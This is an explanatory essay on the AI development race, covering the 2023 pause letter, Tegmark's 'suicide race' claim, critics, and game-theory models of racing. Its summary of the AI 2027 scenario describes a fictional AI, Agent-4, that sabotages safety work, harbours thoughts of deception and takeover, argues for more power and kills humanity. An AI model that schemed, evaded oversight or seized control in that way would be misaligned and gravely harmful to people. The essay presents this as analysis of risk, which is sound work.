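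The letter also arrived when the press was already becoming warier. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared 5,846 articles from before and after ChatGPT's launch and found a shift "towards a more cautious and even alarmist stance". The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarizes a study of leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, which found a recurring theme of "open-ended technological inevitability" between 2020 and September 2023. Neither study isolates the effect of the letter, but the second suggests an obstacle for anyone proposing a pause, because readers who think a technology is bound to arrive will see little point in stopping it.

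In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, the newsletter of DeepLearning.AI, an education company, called the pause "ill-advised" and said it had received far more attention than it deserved. The newsletter also said that "AI doomsayers" had done a much better job than optimists of framing progress in AI.

### The charge of hype

The angriest criticism came from researchers the institute had cited in support. The first work in the letter's notes is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell. A "stochastic parrot" is a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. The four researchers did not think anyone was building a mind, and their paper is about the biases in such programs and the environmental harm they do.

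Gebru's research institute, DAIR, published *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* within days in reply to the letter. The statement describes the harms of AI as "real and present" and attributes them to the acts of people and corporations. It lists the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, a flood of synthetic images and text, and the concentration of power in a few hands. It agrees with some of the letter's proposals but argues that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadow them. PC Gamer quotes the statement at length.

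"Yes, AI labs are locked in an out-of-control race," Bender wrote in a post quoted in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, but she added that no one had developed a "digital mind". Her group objected to the idea that society could only slow the race down and adapt to its results. They called the race "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run" but a series of decisions made for profit. This is also a counter-narrative, and in one respect a more hopeful one, because executives who chose to race could also choose not to.

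The philosopher Émile Torres went further and told Popular Science that the people now raising the alarm had helped start the race. In Torres's account, believers in a wonderful far future promoted AGI as humanity's savior, billionaires believed them and funded companies to build it, and the believers then became frightened by how fast the work was moving. This is a version of the claim that talk of a race creates one, except that the talk here expressed hope for AGI rather than fear of China.

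The institute answered that present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive" and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act. Later research supports the institute on the narrower question of whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in which 10,800 participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. Participants worried much more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe, and headlines about catastrophe did not reduce that worry. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviewed the wider evidence and found the distraction argument "largely unsupported", because attention to present harms had held steady or grown.

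An online experiment can measure what people worry about after reading a headline, but not how senators spend their time or foundations their money, both of which concerned the critics. Their complaint about concentrated power still holds up. Their objection that "human-competitive" systems were imaginary was weaker, and it has become harder to defend now that coding agents do much of the engineering at AI companies.

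### Rivals and enforcement

The Center for Data Innovation, an industry-backed group, objected to the pause on the day the letter was published, warning against "allowing China to gain an advantage", according to ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* (2023). The Future of Life Institute replied in its FAQs that nobody wins by building an uncontrollable system, and that six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

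The argument about catching up works only for a short pause. If the safety work needed two or three years, as the institute's own standard implied, the lead would be at risk unless Chinese developers stopped too. Tegmark addressed this harder case in September in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023). He called the problem "overhyped" and a favorite tool of lobbyists. He argued that China had cracked down on its technology companies harder than America had because the Communist Party is terrified that one of them will build a superintelligence and overthrow it. In his view, each government could therefore restrain its own companies out of self-interest, then negotiate with the others. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, argued in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that China's approval process for chatbots showed that a government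 can slow their release if it wants to. But a state that censors chatbots may still be happy to train very powerful models, so the approval process is stronger evidence of China's ability to stop than of its willingness.

Enforcement was a more immediate problem. The letter called for a verifiable pause but didn't specify who would verify it or what would happen to a company that cheated. The institute's main precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. That pause held, but the biologists were mostly academics in publicly funded laboratories, and none of them stood to lose customers to a rival. Tegmark later suggested two measures that fit AI better, though both would need a government. He told Albergotti that the largest data centers use so much power that they are detectable from space,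 and that makers of AI chips could be required to report who their big customers are.

### What followed

No major company paused. Six months after the letter, Gizmodo (2023) called the supposed pause "more like a firing gun". Aguirre (2024) wrote in the letter's anniversary post, *The Pause Letter*, that if anything the companies had sped up.

Governments were more active. Within a year, President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. Aguirre lists all of these, but it is unclear how much the letter contributed. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and ChatGPT alone might have drawn politicians' attention to AI. None of these measures stopped anyone from training a larger model, and President Trump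 revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

Tegmark said in September 2023 that he had never expected an immediate pause. He had wanted to make it safe to ask whether AI should slow down, because people with doubts feared being called Luddites. The letter did well by that measure. Axios credited it with helping to "normalize expressing deep AI fears", though the investor and AI entrepreneur Reid Hoffman thought the letter's authors had been "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

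That month Tegmark told the Guardian that executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom". The institute had written much the same in its FAQs. It believed that company leaders would like to pause but felt pressure from competitors, which a joint commitment would relieve.

The companies' refusal fits this diagnosis, but executives may simply have thought the danger too small to justify a pause, or wanted too badly to be first. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive who signed the letter, suspected ambition. He asked Struckman and Kupiec whether people with a "once-in-a-lifetime chance" to deliver AGI would let a group of researchers get in the way. Companies' responses to rules that would also bind their rivals are a better test, since a firm that is racing only because the others are should welcome such rules. Aguirre instead accused the big technology companies of "aggressively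 lobbying against regulation". He is a campaigner, and a company may oppose a law because it is badly written or leaves foreign rivals free, but competition still does not seem to be the whole explanation.

The letter was a flawed remedy by its own account of the race. If each company keeps going because it expects the others to, it needs some assurance that they will stop. An open letter cannot provide that, because it comes with no way to check whether the companies comply. The institute seems to have understood this, since it asked governments to act if the companies failed to agree, but no government did so.

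By September 2023 Tegmark had turned to a different approach. Like Harris and Raskin, he wanted companies to show first that a system was safe, and he proposed that they show this to an agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. The time this took would amount to a pause on the riskiest work. Aguirre now spoke of "slowing down" and hoped for American legislation in 2024, which Congress did not pass. In 2025 the institute went further than the letter with a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

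Concern about speed grew inside the companies, but there was little support for a pause. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 staff at several leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" AI. They were especially worried about systems that design their own successors faster than people can follow, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. "They don't want a pause," said Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who had talked to many of them. Amodei, who called for a slowdown two months later, still thought a pause had made little sense in 2023.

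## Max Tegmark's "suicide race" and the claim that nobody wins

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, a TIME essay published a month after the open letter, Tegmark (2023) called the race to superintelligence "probably a suicide race whose only winner is 'it'", meaning the machine.

*Don't Look Up* is a 2021 Netflix satire in which people deny, ignore and try to profit from an object that is about to hit Earth. Tegmark lists responses to AI that he finds just as foolish, from "There is no asteroid" to "We deserve getting hit by an asteroid". The phrase "suicide race" appears under "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first", his parody of people who answer any proposal for a pause with "But China!" He does not see why losing control to Chinese minds should be scarier than losing it to alien digital minds that do not care about people.

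Tegmark (2024) used the phrase again in October 2024 in *The Hopium Wars*, which applied the word "hopium", slang for comforting false hope, to a strategy that Amodei had called the "entente". Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would improve its AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and gain military superiority, then share the benefits with countries that joined it. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", with democracies on top as they were when the Soviet Union fell, but Tegmark expected an "eternal 1984" with a machine as Big Brother.

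Tegmark also defined a suicide race as one in which both sides lose massively once either crosses the finish line, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He used the phrase the next month at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. In his talk there, which Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* reported, he quoted the computer in the film *WarGames*: "The only winning move is not to play." Soon afterward he made the same case against the congressional commission that wanted an AGI Manhattan Project.

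By the opening night of Web Summit, Tegmark was making a stronger claim. In 2023 he had applied it to superintelligence and included a "probably". Now he said that "whoever gets AGI first is going to lose control to this future machine species", according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* (2024). The new version is catchier but harder to defend, because people could probably contain a machine about as clever as they are more easily than one far cleverer. Tegmark thinks the difference hardly matters, since he expects AGI to lead to superintelligence quickly.

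By 2026 Tegmark was putting more weight on the idea that superintelligent AI could become a new species. In October, *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, summarized an interview in which he said that people keep horses because they are useful or likable, but destroy ants that get in the way. He said superintelligent robots that wanted to cover California with data centers might treat its residents like the ants.

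The idea behind the phrase is much older. A reader of *The Hopium Wars* posted a passage from Stanisław Lem's 1959 novel *The Investigation*, in which a character predicts that both sides in the nuclear arms race will hand their planning to computers. Each computer will first demand a bigger computer, and people will end up as pawns. The character's remedy is "Agreement at any price", which is more demanding than refusing to play.

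### The argument and its critics

Tegmark's argument has four steps:

1. AI companies can build superintelligence, perhaps soon.
2. Nobody knows how to control it or how to give it goals that suit people.
3. Racing leaves too little time to find out.
4. So whoever builds it first loses control of it, and everyone else loses too.

The last step also assumes that a superintelligence outside human control would be bad for people. Tegmark's example is the West African black rhino. People did not hate rhinos, he writes, but were smarter and had other plans for the animals' habitat and horns. He expects a machine with almost any open-ended goal to take resources in the same way.

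Sceptics about superintelligence reject the first step of this argument. Newport (2026), a computer scientist, argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that OpenAI and Anthropic have no idea how to build superintelligence and that enlarging today's language models will not be nearly enough. Newport calls recursive self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with the engineering.

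Tegmark had already answered part of this in 2023. The mathematician Irving J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, never assumed that a machine would keep the same design as it improved. Tegmark points out that people advanced by inventing printing, universities and computers, not by growing bigger brains. Einstein's brain ran on 12 watts and learned from far less data than GPT-4, which means that much better designs must exist, and an AGI could look for them.

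This is a better argument that superintelligence is possible than that it is near. But the early part of the loop now looks plausible. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic's employees, when surveyed, estimated a fourfold speedup in coding from AI, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. The three forecasters suspect that this is an overestimate, and Daniel Kokotajlo's own figure is about two times, but even that would be a large effect on the people building the next model. Newport's view doesn't support racing either, because if superintelligence can't be built, nobody can use it to dominate the world.

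Optimists about alignment reject the second step. Tegmark complains that most alignment work trains models not to say bad things, when the aim should be models that don't want bad things. He compares this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. When he challenged readers of *The Hopium Wars* to produce a real plan, a commenter called Noosphere89 proposed training a system on large amounts of synthetic data that show human values, before it is capable enough to fool its developers. Noosphere89 added that only one of the many possible methods has to work.

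Tegmark replied that the plan contained no proofs and no numerical limits on the risk, although regulators require such limits for far less dangerous machines. A jet engine, for instance, must have less than a 0.0001 percent chance of failing in any hour. Noosphere89 thought that proofs were unnecessary and that several imperfect safeguards could cover one another's gaps.

Tegmark has the better argument about what a company should have to show before it builds such a machine. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean the first builder will fail. Another commenter wrote that the contest is "not clearly a suicide race" for this reason, while agreeing that a plan that might work doesn't justify going at full speed.

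Aschenbrenner disputes the third step because he thinks a long lead would leave time for safety work. Tegmark answers that a Western sprint virtually guarantees a Chinese one, and that both sides would then cut corners. A commenter objected that some officials may want AGI in a sealed laboratory, if only to learn how dangerous a rival's copy would be. Warnings would make these officials spend more on the race, unless they also came to believe that the AGI could escape.

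A few people accept the whole argument and welcome the result. Tegmark names the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who sees smarter machines as humanity's worthy successors. Tegmark objects that a handful of people have no right to decide this for everyone else, and he predicts they would lose a global referendum badly.

### When a rival's victory looks worse

The hardest critics to answer are those who accept that AI could escape control but fear a permanent dictatorship more. Noosphere89 thought this was the real disagreement between Tegmark and Amodei. Another commenter suggested that the two sides might agree about dictatorship and differ only about control, and wrote the point as a formula:

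P(permanent dictatorship) = P(people keep control of AI) × P(permanent dictatorship, if they keep control)

Suppose both sides put the last term at 80 percent. Someone who is 90 percent sure that people will keep control then sees a 72 percent chance of permanent dictatorship. Someone who sees only a 10 percent chance of keeping control puts the chance of dictatorship at 8 percent, because in most futures no human, including a dictator, would be in control. Two people with the same opinion of the Chinese government can therefore disagree about whether to race.

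Tegmark replied that building AGI would be "crazy" even for someone who thought dictatorship much more likely than extinction, as long as nobody had a convincing plan for control. Each side could keep building powerful AI that it can control, and nuclear deterrence would still discourage both from attacking.

That works if both sides hold back. If China is certain to build AGI, an American government might race even if it would probably lose control of the machine. If the chance of losing control is 60 percent whoever builds it, staying out leaves the United States with that danger and a 40 percent chance of Chinese dominance, while racing gives it some chance of winning. The calculation changes if a second racer makes the danger much worse, or if American restraint would make China slow down. The phrase "suicide race" obscures this problem because it assumes that loss of control is certain,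 which would mean neither side could win.

### Tegmark's prediction that governments would step in

Tegmark calls the competition a "suicide race," but he does not expect it to continue to the end. In 2023 he argued that each government would restrain its own companies to protect its own power. In Lisbon he turned this argument into a prediction. Each government would first set safety standards at home, as it did for medicines and airplanes, without waiting for the other. The two would then start to worry about North Korea or some other country, and would push the rest of the world to sign a moratorium on AGI until someone had solved the problem of control.

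Tegmark puts an agreement between rivals near the end of his plan, while most proposals for slowing the race begin with one. By then, both governments would already have rules they want other countries to follow. In the meantime, they could go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, which is controllable AI that helps with specific goals such as curing diseases or preventing car crashes. AGI would stay off the market, like a drug that has not passed its trials, and standards would also cover the development of any AGI that might be uncontrollable.

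Readers of *The Hopium Wars* objected to this plan. They argued that a government could impose strict standards on consumer products while secretly building AGI for its military, and that it might accept some risk of losing control if it thought the alternative was defeat. One commenter expected better algorithms and cheaper hardware to bring dangerous AI within reach of small data centers, and then home computers, within about ten years. Enforcement would then require extreme surveillance, in the commenter's view.

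Others objected to the term "tool AI". If it means AI that people can control, telling companies to build only tool AI is much like telling them to build AI safely. A controllable assistant could also help someone write an uncontrollable one. Tegmark agreed that standards would have to ban completely unrestricted assistants. In his Lisbon talk he proposed a way to check the tools, in which a powerful but untrusted AI writes a program and a mathematical proof that the program meets its requirements. People don't have to understand how the AI found the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. But someone still has to write down the requirements, which is far easier for a calculator than for a program that gives medical advice.

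When asked why governments had not acted, Tegmark said their leaders did not understand the stakes, and he blamed a disinformation campaign like those for tobacco and leaded gasoline. He may be right, but this explanation makes his prediction hard to test, because any government that keeps racing can count as one that hasn't understood yet.

### Katja Grace and the thin ice

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that the winner is doomed. Her essay *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, which TIME published on May 31, 2023, begins by describing an ordinary arms race. Two countries keep buying weapons because whichever stops will lose, even though neither gains on the other.

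Grace argues that AI may be different because the winner may be the AI itself, which "can make rushing the losing move". Whether it does depends on several things that she lists:

- how much safety a developer gains by going slower
- how much one developer's safety work protects everyone
- whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster
- how much the danger grows when more developers speed up
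- how the others respond

She compares the race to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that although sprinting might break the ice, Bob may be about to sprint anyway, and he would do it less carefully.

Walking could be the better choice even for a selfish person. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that sprinting raises my chance of arriving first by 20 percentage points and the chance that the ice breaks by 5 points. Then sprinting is worth it only if falling in is less than four times as bad as arriving second. If second place still means a good share of the riches, and falling in means drowning, I should walk whether or not Bob has promised anything. If Bob takes everything when he arrives first, sprinting may be the better choice.

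This is more useful than Tegmark's version because it turns a slogan into questions that people can investigate, and it allows for a race that is only somewhat dangerous. Its weak point is that the crowd does not choose the speed. Grace concedes that it may hardly matter to most of us whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors who want fame and fortune might care a great deal. She answers that everyone else should be wary of letting them decide, and that people on the ice can talk, make commitments and ask governments for rules.

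Readers kept objecting that the companies are plainly racing. Grace replied in 2026 that people can play chess fiercely in a room where all the prizes are for checkers, so the companies' behavior does not show what would be good for them. More recently, she has compared the situation to several cities, each hauling a huge wooden horse through its gates before its enemies can get theirs in. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, and the neighbors' hauling is little reason to want the biggest one.

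### *AI 2027*: the claim as a story

In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) presented the argument as a thriller, a month-by-month scenario by a team of forecasters under Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote the Moloch essay, revised the scenario's prose to make it more engaging. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

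The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is close behind, partly because China has stolen one of OpenBrain's models. By late 2027 OpenBrain depends on a system called Agent-4, which has goals of its own. Researchers have evidence of this but no proof. When they add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some safety tasks, as though the noise had disrupted an effort to sabotage them. Probes of its internal activity also repeatedly detect thoughts about deception and takeover.

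The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to an older model. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. After someone leaks the researchers' memo to the press, a committee of company and government representatives has to decide, and the story splits in two.

In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. Its AI cites the contest with China to argue for more and more responsibility, and the government deploys it throughout the military. Once there are enough robots that the AI no longer needs people, it releases a bioweapon that kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Outside researchers come in, and the company switches to a design whose reasoning people can read. They can then catch bad goals early and build a superintelligence that obeys its overseers.

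The race ending almost exactly matches Tegmark's suicide race, but the slowdown ending contradicts his claim that nobody wins. In it, the United States slows down, learns to control its AI and still comes out ahead. China's superintelligence escapes its makers' control, and the American side gains its cooperation in exchange for resources in deep space. The winner is a small committee that has power over the whole world and uses it fairly well. The team thinks slowing down is the better choice but warns that this ending "is not a recommendation".

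The story makes the third step of the argument easier to believe, because it shows how things could go wrong without anyone on the committee being stupid or wicked. The members have ambiguous evidence, a rival two months behind them and personal power to lose if they slow down. But a story cannot show that any of this is likely, and the team calls predicting superhuman AI an "impossible task".

### What the forecasters have revised

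The team has changed its dates more than once. When it published the scenario, it considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but Kokotajlo gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland by 2031. By January 2026 they had moved those even-chance dates to December 2030 and January 2035 respectively, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario.

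Newspapers treated this as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. The forecasters complained that several such reports exaggerated the change by comparing the year previously judged most likely with a different sort of estimate from a new model.

Then AI coding improved faster than they expected. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both men's dates for AGI about a year and a half earlier. By August the forecasters judged events to be moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. At 75 percent, by mid-2027 an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.

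Their wrong prediction about China matters more for the race than the dates do. In the scenario, China "wakes up" in mid-2026 and starts to merge its AI companies into a national project. The forecasters wrote in August that, as far as they could tell, this had not happened. A company can still face a close rival without a national project. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) rewrites the story with two American competitors only one month behind OpenBrain, which its author thought was closer to the real state of the industry.

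The team has also moved from predicting to recommending. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a future the team would like to see, in which the United States and China agree to slow down, each checks that the other is doing so, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Companies in several countries would advance slowly and publish nearly everything except the models themselves so that outsiders could check their work. Kokotajlo told Axios, for *First look* (2026), that it is worth recommending a good plan "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

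### Two camps

After the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, Tegmark argued that people who worry about AI safety had split into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, Moloch, weak regulation or China, and that their own company or country should therefore build it first. Camp B says not to race at all, because the result would be uncontrollable, tyrannical or deadly.

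People from both camps, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, had signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Tegmark says he invited the head of every leading American AI company to sign the 2025 statement, and none did. He says Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines. He adds that you can't always tell someone's camp from their employer, since one person at a top company told him that only fear for their career had kept them from signing.

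The division is useful because reporters often lump both groups together as "doomers", though someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may still be working as fast as possible to build it. But the division leaves little room for people in between. Kokotajlo's team wants companies to keep moving toward superintelligence, as Camp A does, but under a binding international deal, as Camp B might. An informal poll of effective altruists, with only 39 votes, found a similar spread of views. Thirteen percent never wanted anyone to build AGI, 26 percent wanted a pause now, 21 percent wanted one if AI reached some threshold, 31 percent preferred other regulation, and 5 percent wanted to speed up in a safe American laboratory.

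## Moloch and the prisoner's dilemma in popular explanations

Camp A gives Moloch as one of its reasons for thinking superintelligence is inevitable. In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch is a god to whom parents sacrificed their children. Allen Ginsberg made him the villain of "Howl", his 1950s poem about what modern civilization does to people. According to *Moloch's bargain*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, Ginsberg got the idea from Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*. Scott Alexander, the blogger who later revised the prose of *AI 2027*, linked Moloch to AI.

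In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) asks who maintains the status quo if everybody hates it. He answers that competition can lead people to an outcome none of them wants, with nobody in charge, and he calls this Moloch, after the demon in Ginsberg's poem.

One of his examples is an island of rats, where the race to the bottom works as it does for the roofers, except that the losers starve instead of going bankrupt. The first arrivals find more food than they can eat and spend their days making art. They breed until the island is full, and after that some rats in every generation starve. One group gives up art to search longer for food, so fewer of its young die. That group gradually crowds out the others, and any rats who go back to art go hungry. The island ends up with as many rats as before, and they are just as close to starving, but they no longer make art.

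Alexander also imagines a country with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate this, but none can safely be the first to stop. Nobody gains from the arrangement, and if everyone stopped on the same day, nobody would have a reason to start again. The rats' case is different, because a rat that drops art gains whatever the other rats do. Alexander calls both cases multipolar traps, but they need different remedies, so it matters a good deal which one the AI race resembles.

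He thinks four things have kept such traps in check: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination through laws and customs. He expects technology to weaken the first three. He hopes for a "Gardener", a superintelligence with human values that is strong enough to end the competition for good. Campaigners now use the image of Moloch against the race, which is odd given its origin, because a reader could easily conclude from his argument that the right people should hurry to build the Gardener.

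### From a blog to the TED stage

For years the idea circulated mainly among Alexander's readers and on forums such as LessWrong. Liv Boeree, a poker champion turned science communicator, brought it to a wider audience. The Future of Life Institute released the podcast episode *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* (2023) in the same month as its open letter. She discussed photo filters, which Harris had used as an example in the Senate, before turning to AI. In May 2023 Harris and Boeree gave a joint talk on the incentives behind climate change, nuclear proliferation and the race to AGI. The image got its most prominent platform in her own TED talk, *The dark side of competition in AI*. TED's blurb calls "Moloch's trap" a force that is "threatening to derail the AI industry". The cardiologist Eric Topol, who met her at a TED conference on AI, then had her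 explain it on his podcast (Topol, in *Liv Boeree*).

Tegmark talked about Moloch on Lex Fridman's podcast, which has a very large audience in the technology world. One listener, the blogger Daniel Miessler (2023), wrote in *Moloch* in April that he had come across the word several times in a few months and never before. He defined it as a race "that'll probably kill us, but that we can't help but run". The idea had become bleaker as it spread, since most of Alexander's examples end in waste or misery rather than extinction, and he discusses at length how people get out of them.

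The fashion and youth culture magazine Dazed also explained Alexander's traps through the nuclear arms race and applied them to superintelligent machines. *AI, Moloch, and the race to the bottom*, an essay by the neuroscientist Ken Mogi on the website of the Institute of Art and Ideas, offered a way out. The Moloch image was still in use in September 2026, when the Spanish newsletter writer Daniel Arjona wrote in the headline of *El pacto de Moloch* (Arjona, 2026) that nobody is going to stop the race. Later that month the Future of Life Institute's *Visualizing Moloch*, another podcast episode, presented a short film about the AI race.

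The name Moloch does not seem to have caught on in national newspapers or on television news. Unlike "race", it takes a paragraph to explain. Harris expressed the same idea on NBC without using the name, telling Lester Holt's viewers that no company could stop alone.

### The prisoner's dilemma, with a catastrophe added

The first trap on Alexander's list is the prisoner's dilemma, which is also the usual way of explaining the AI race. In the original story, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both serve more time if both betray than if both keep quiet.

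An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to AI. Two sides each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 3. A side gets more by racing whether its rival holds back (10 rather than 6) or races (3 rather than 0). Both sides therefore race and get 3 each, though each would have got 6 if both had held back.

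The prisoner's dilemma has a weakness as an argument against racing, because it makes racing the sensible choice for each side. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use such a matrix to present the case *for* racing, which they then reject. Anyone who explains the race as a prisoner's dilemma has already granted the main point of that case, that a country would be foolish to hold back alone.

The payoffs also leave out the danger that the counter-narratives are about. Suppose racing can cause a catastrophe that leaves both sides with −100 instead of the usual payoffs. The chance of catastrophe is *q* if one side races and *r* if both do. If the rival holds back, racing is now worth 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, or 10 − 110*q*. Holding back is still worth 6, so racing is better only if *q* is below 4/110, about 3.6 percent. If the rival races, racing too is worth 3 − 103*r* and holding back is worth −100*q*.

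| *q* (one races) | *r* (both race) | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 6 | 7.8 | −2 | 0.94 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 5% | 6 | 4.5 | −5 | −2.15 | Stag hunt |
| 2% | 10% | 6 | 7.8 | −2 | −7.3 | Chicken |
| 5% | 10% | 6 | 4.5 | −5 | −7.3 | Restraint always best |

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Both would rather have the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the other to help will go after a hare instead. The shock country is similar, because everyone would gladly stop if they could count on everyone else to stop. In chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Chicken may be the worst of these games for AI, because a side that convinces its rival it will never slow down gets its way, so both have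 a reason to look reckless.

Small changes in *q* and *r* turn one game into another, and nobody knows the true values, so the two sides act on what they believe. Suppose Washington puts both chances at 2 percent and Beijing puts both at 5 percent. Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing would hold back if Washington did, but since Washington races, Beijing does better to race too. Convincing only the more worried government of the danger therefore leaves both sides racing.

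The example also shows a limit to what warnings can do. If *q* and *r* are equal and the rival is already racing, joining in is always better, even if the catastrophe means a loss of a million instead of 100, because that loss is the same either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the whole AGI race this way, with a shared catastrophe that "cancels out" when each player compares its options. This is too strong as a general rule, because restraint may slow the rival, and a second racer may add to the danger.

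### Temptation or mistrust?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, a reply to the proposal for an American AGI Manhattan Project, argue that the race between states is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. For the sake of argument, they accept the assumptions of those who favor racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. They then argue that a race would bring a real risk of war, of losing control of the superintelligence, or of wrecking the winner's political system. A state that wants to survive should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and would race only if it expected the other side to.

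Their payoff table seems to have two entries swapped. With the table as printed, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival races, so trust would not matter. Their text makes clear which game they mean.

The best example in these popular explanations begins as an argument for racing. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad and cares only about its own survival, it will build the machine, even though doing so risks everyone's lives. But it would choose not to build if the chance of China building one fell below 10 percent. Inspections could lower that chance enough without changing what either government wants.

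Katzke and Futerman argue that verification can be "far from perfect", because the worse the race looks, the less certain each side has to be that the other will hold back. The invented payoffs show the same pattern. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent whether one side races or both do, a side does better by holding back when it is at least 28 percent sure its rival will too. If the chance is 5 percent, it has to be about 66 percent sure, and at 4 percent, about 88 percent sure. Governments that think the danger is great could accept rough checks, while those that think it only just outweighs the prize would want something close to proof.

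Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing also acts as a signal that makes opponents more likely to race. This does no harm in a prisoner's dilemma, because the opponent was going to race anyway, but in a stag hunt it forfeits the best outcome, in which neither side races.

Katzke and Futerman's argument depends heavily on the assumption that states want to survive more than they want to win. Leaders may value victory differently from the people they govern. A president might count sole victory as worth 20 rather than 10, whether from ambition, ideology or the expectation of being in charge afterward. With both chances of catastrophe at 5 percent, racing alone is then worth 14 to that president, compared with 6 for joint restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Citizens who share the danger but little of the glory are still in a stag hunt. A model that treats each country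 as one player cannot show this disagreement.

The physicist Arthur Compton, recalling the fear that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Rendall and colleagues worry about officials who would rather take that risk than accept defeat. With such leaders, the first task is to change how they see defeat, and inspectors can do little about that.

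### "Racing to the Precipice"

Economists and philosophers have also built models with more than two players. One of the earliest is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Its rules are simple:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
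- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI.
- That AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" toward its rivals.

A team with no enmity does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave aside higher values, which would describe teams that prefer disaster to a rival's victory. The number *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

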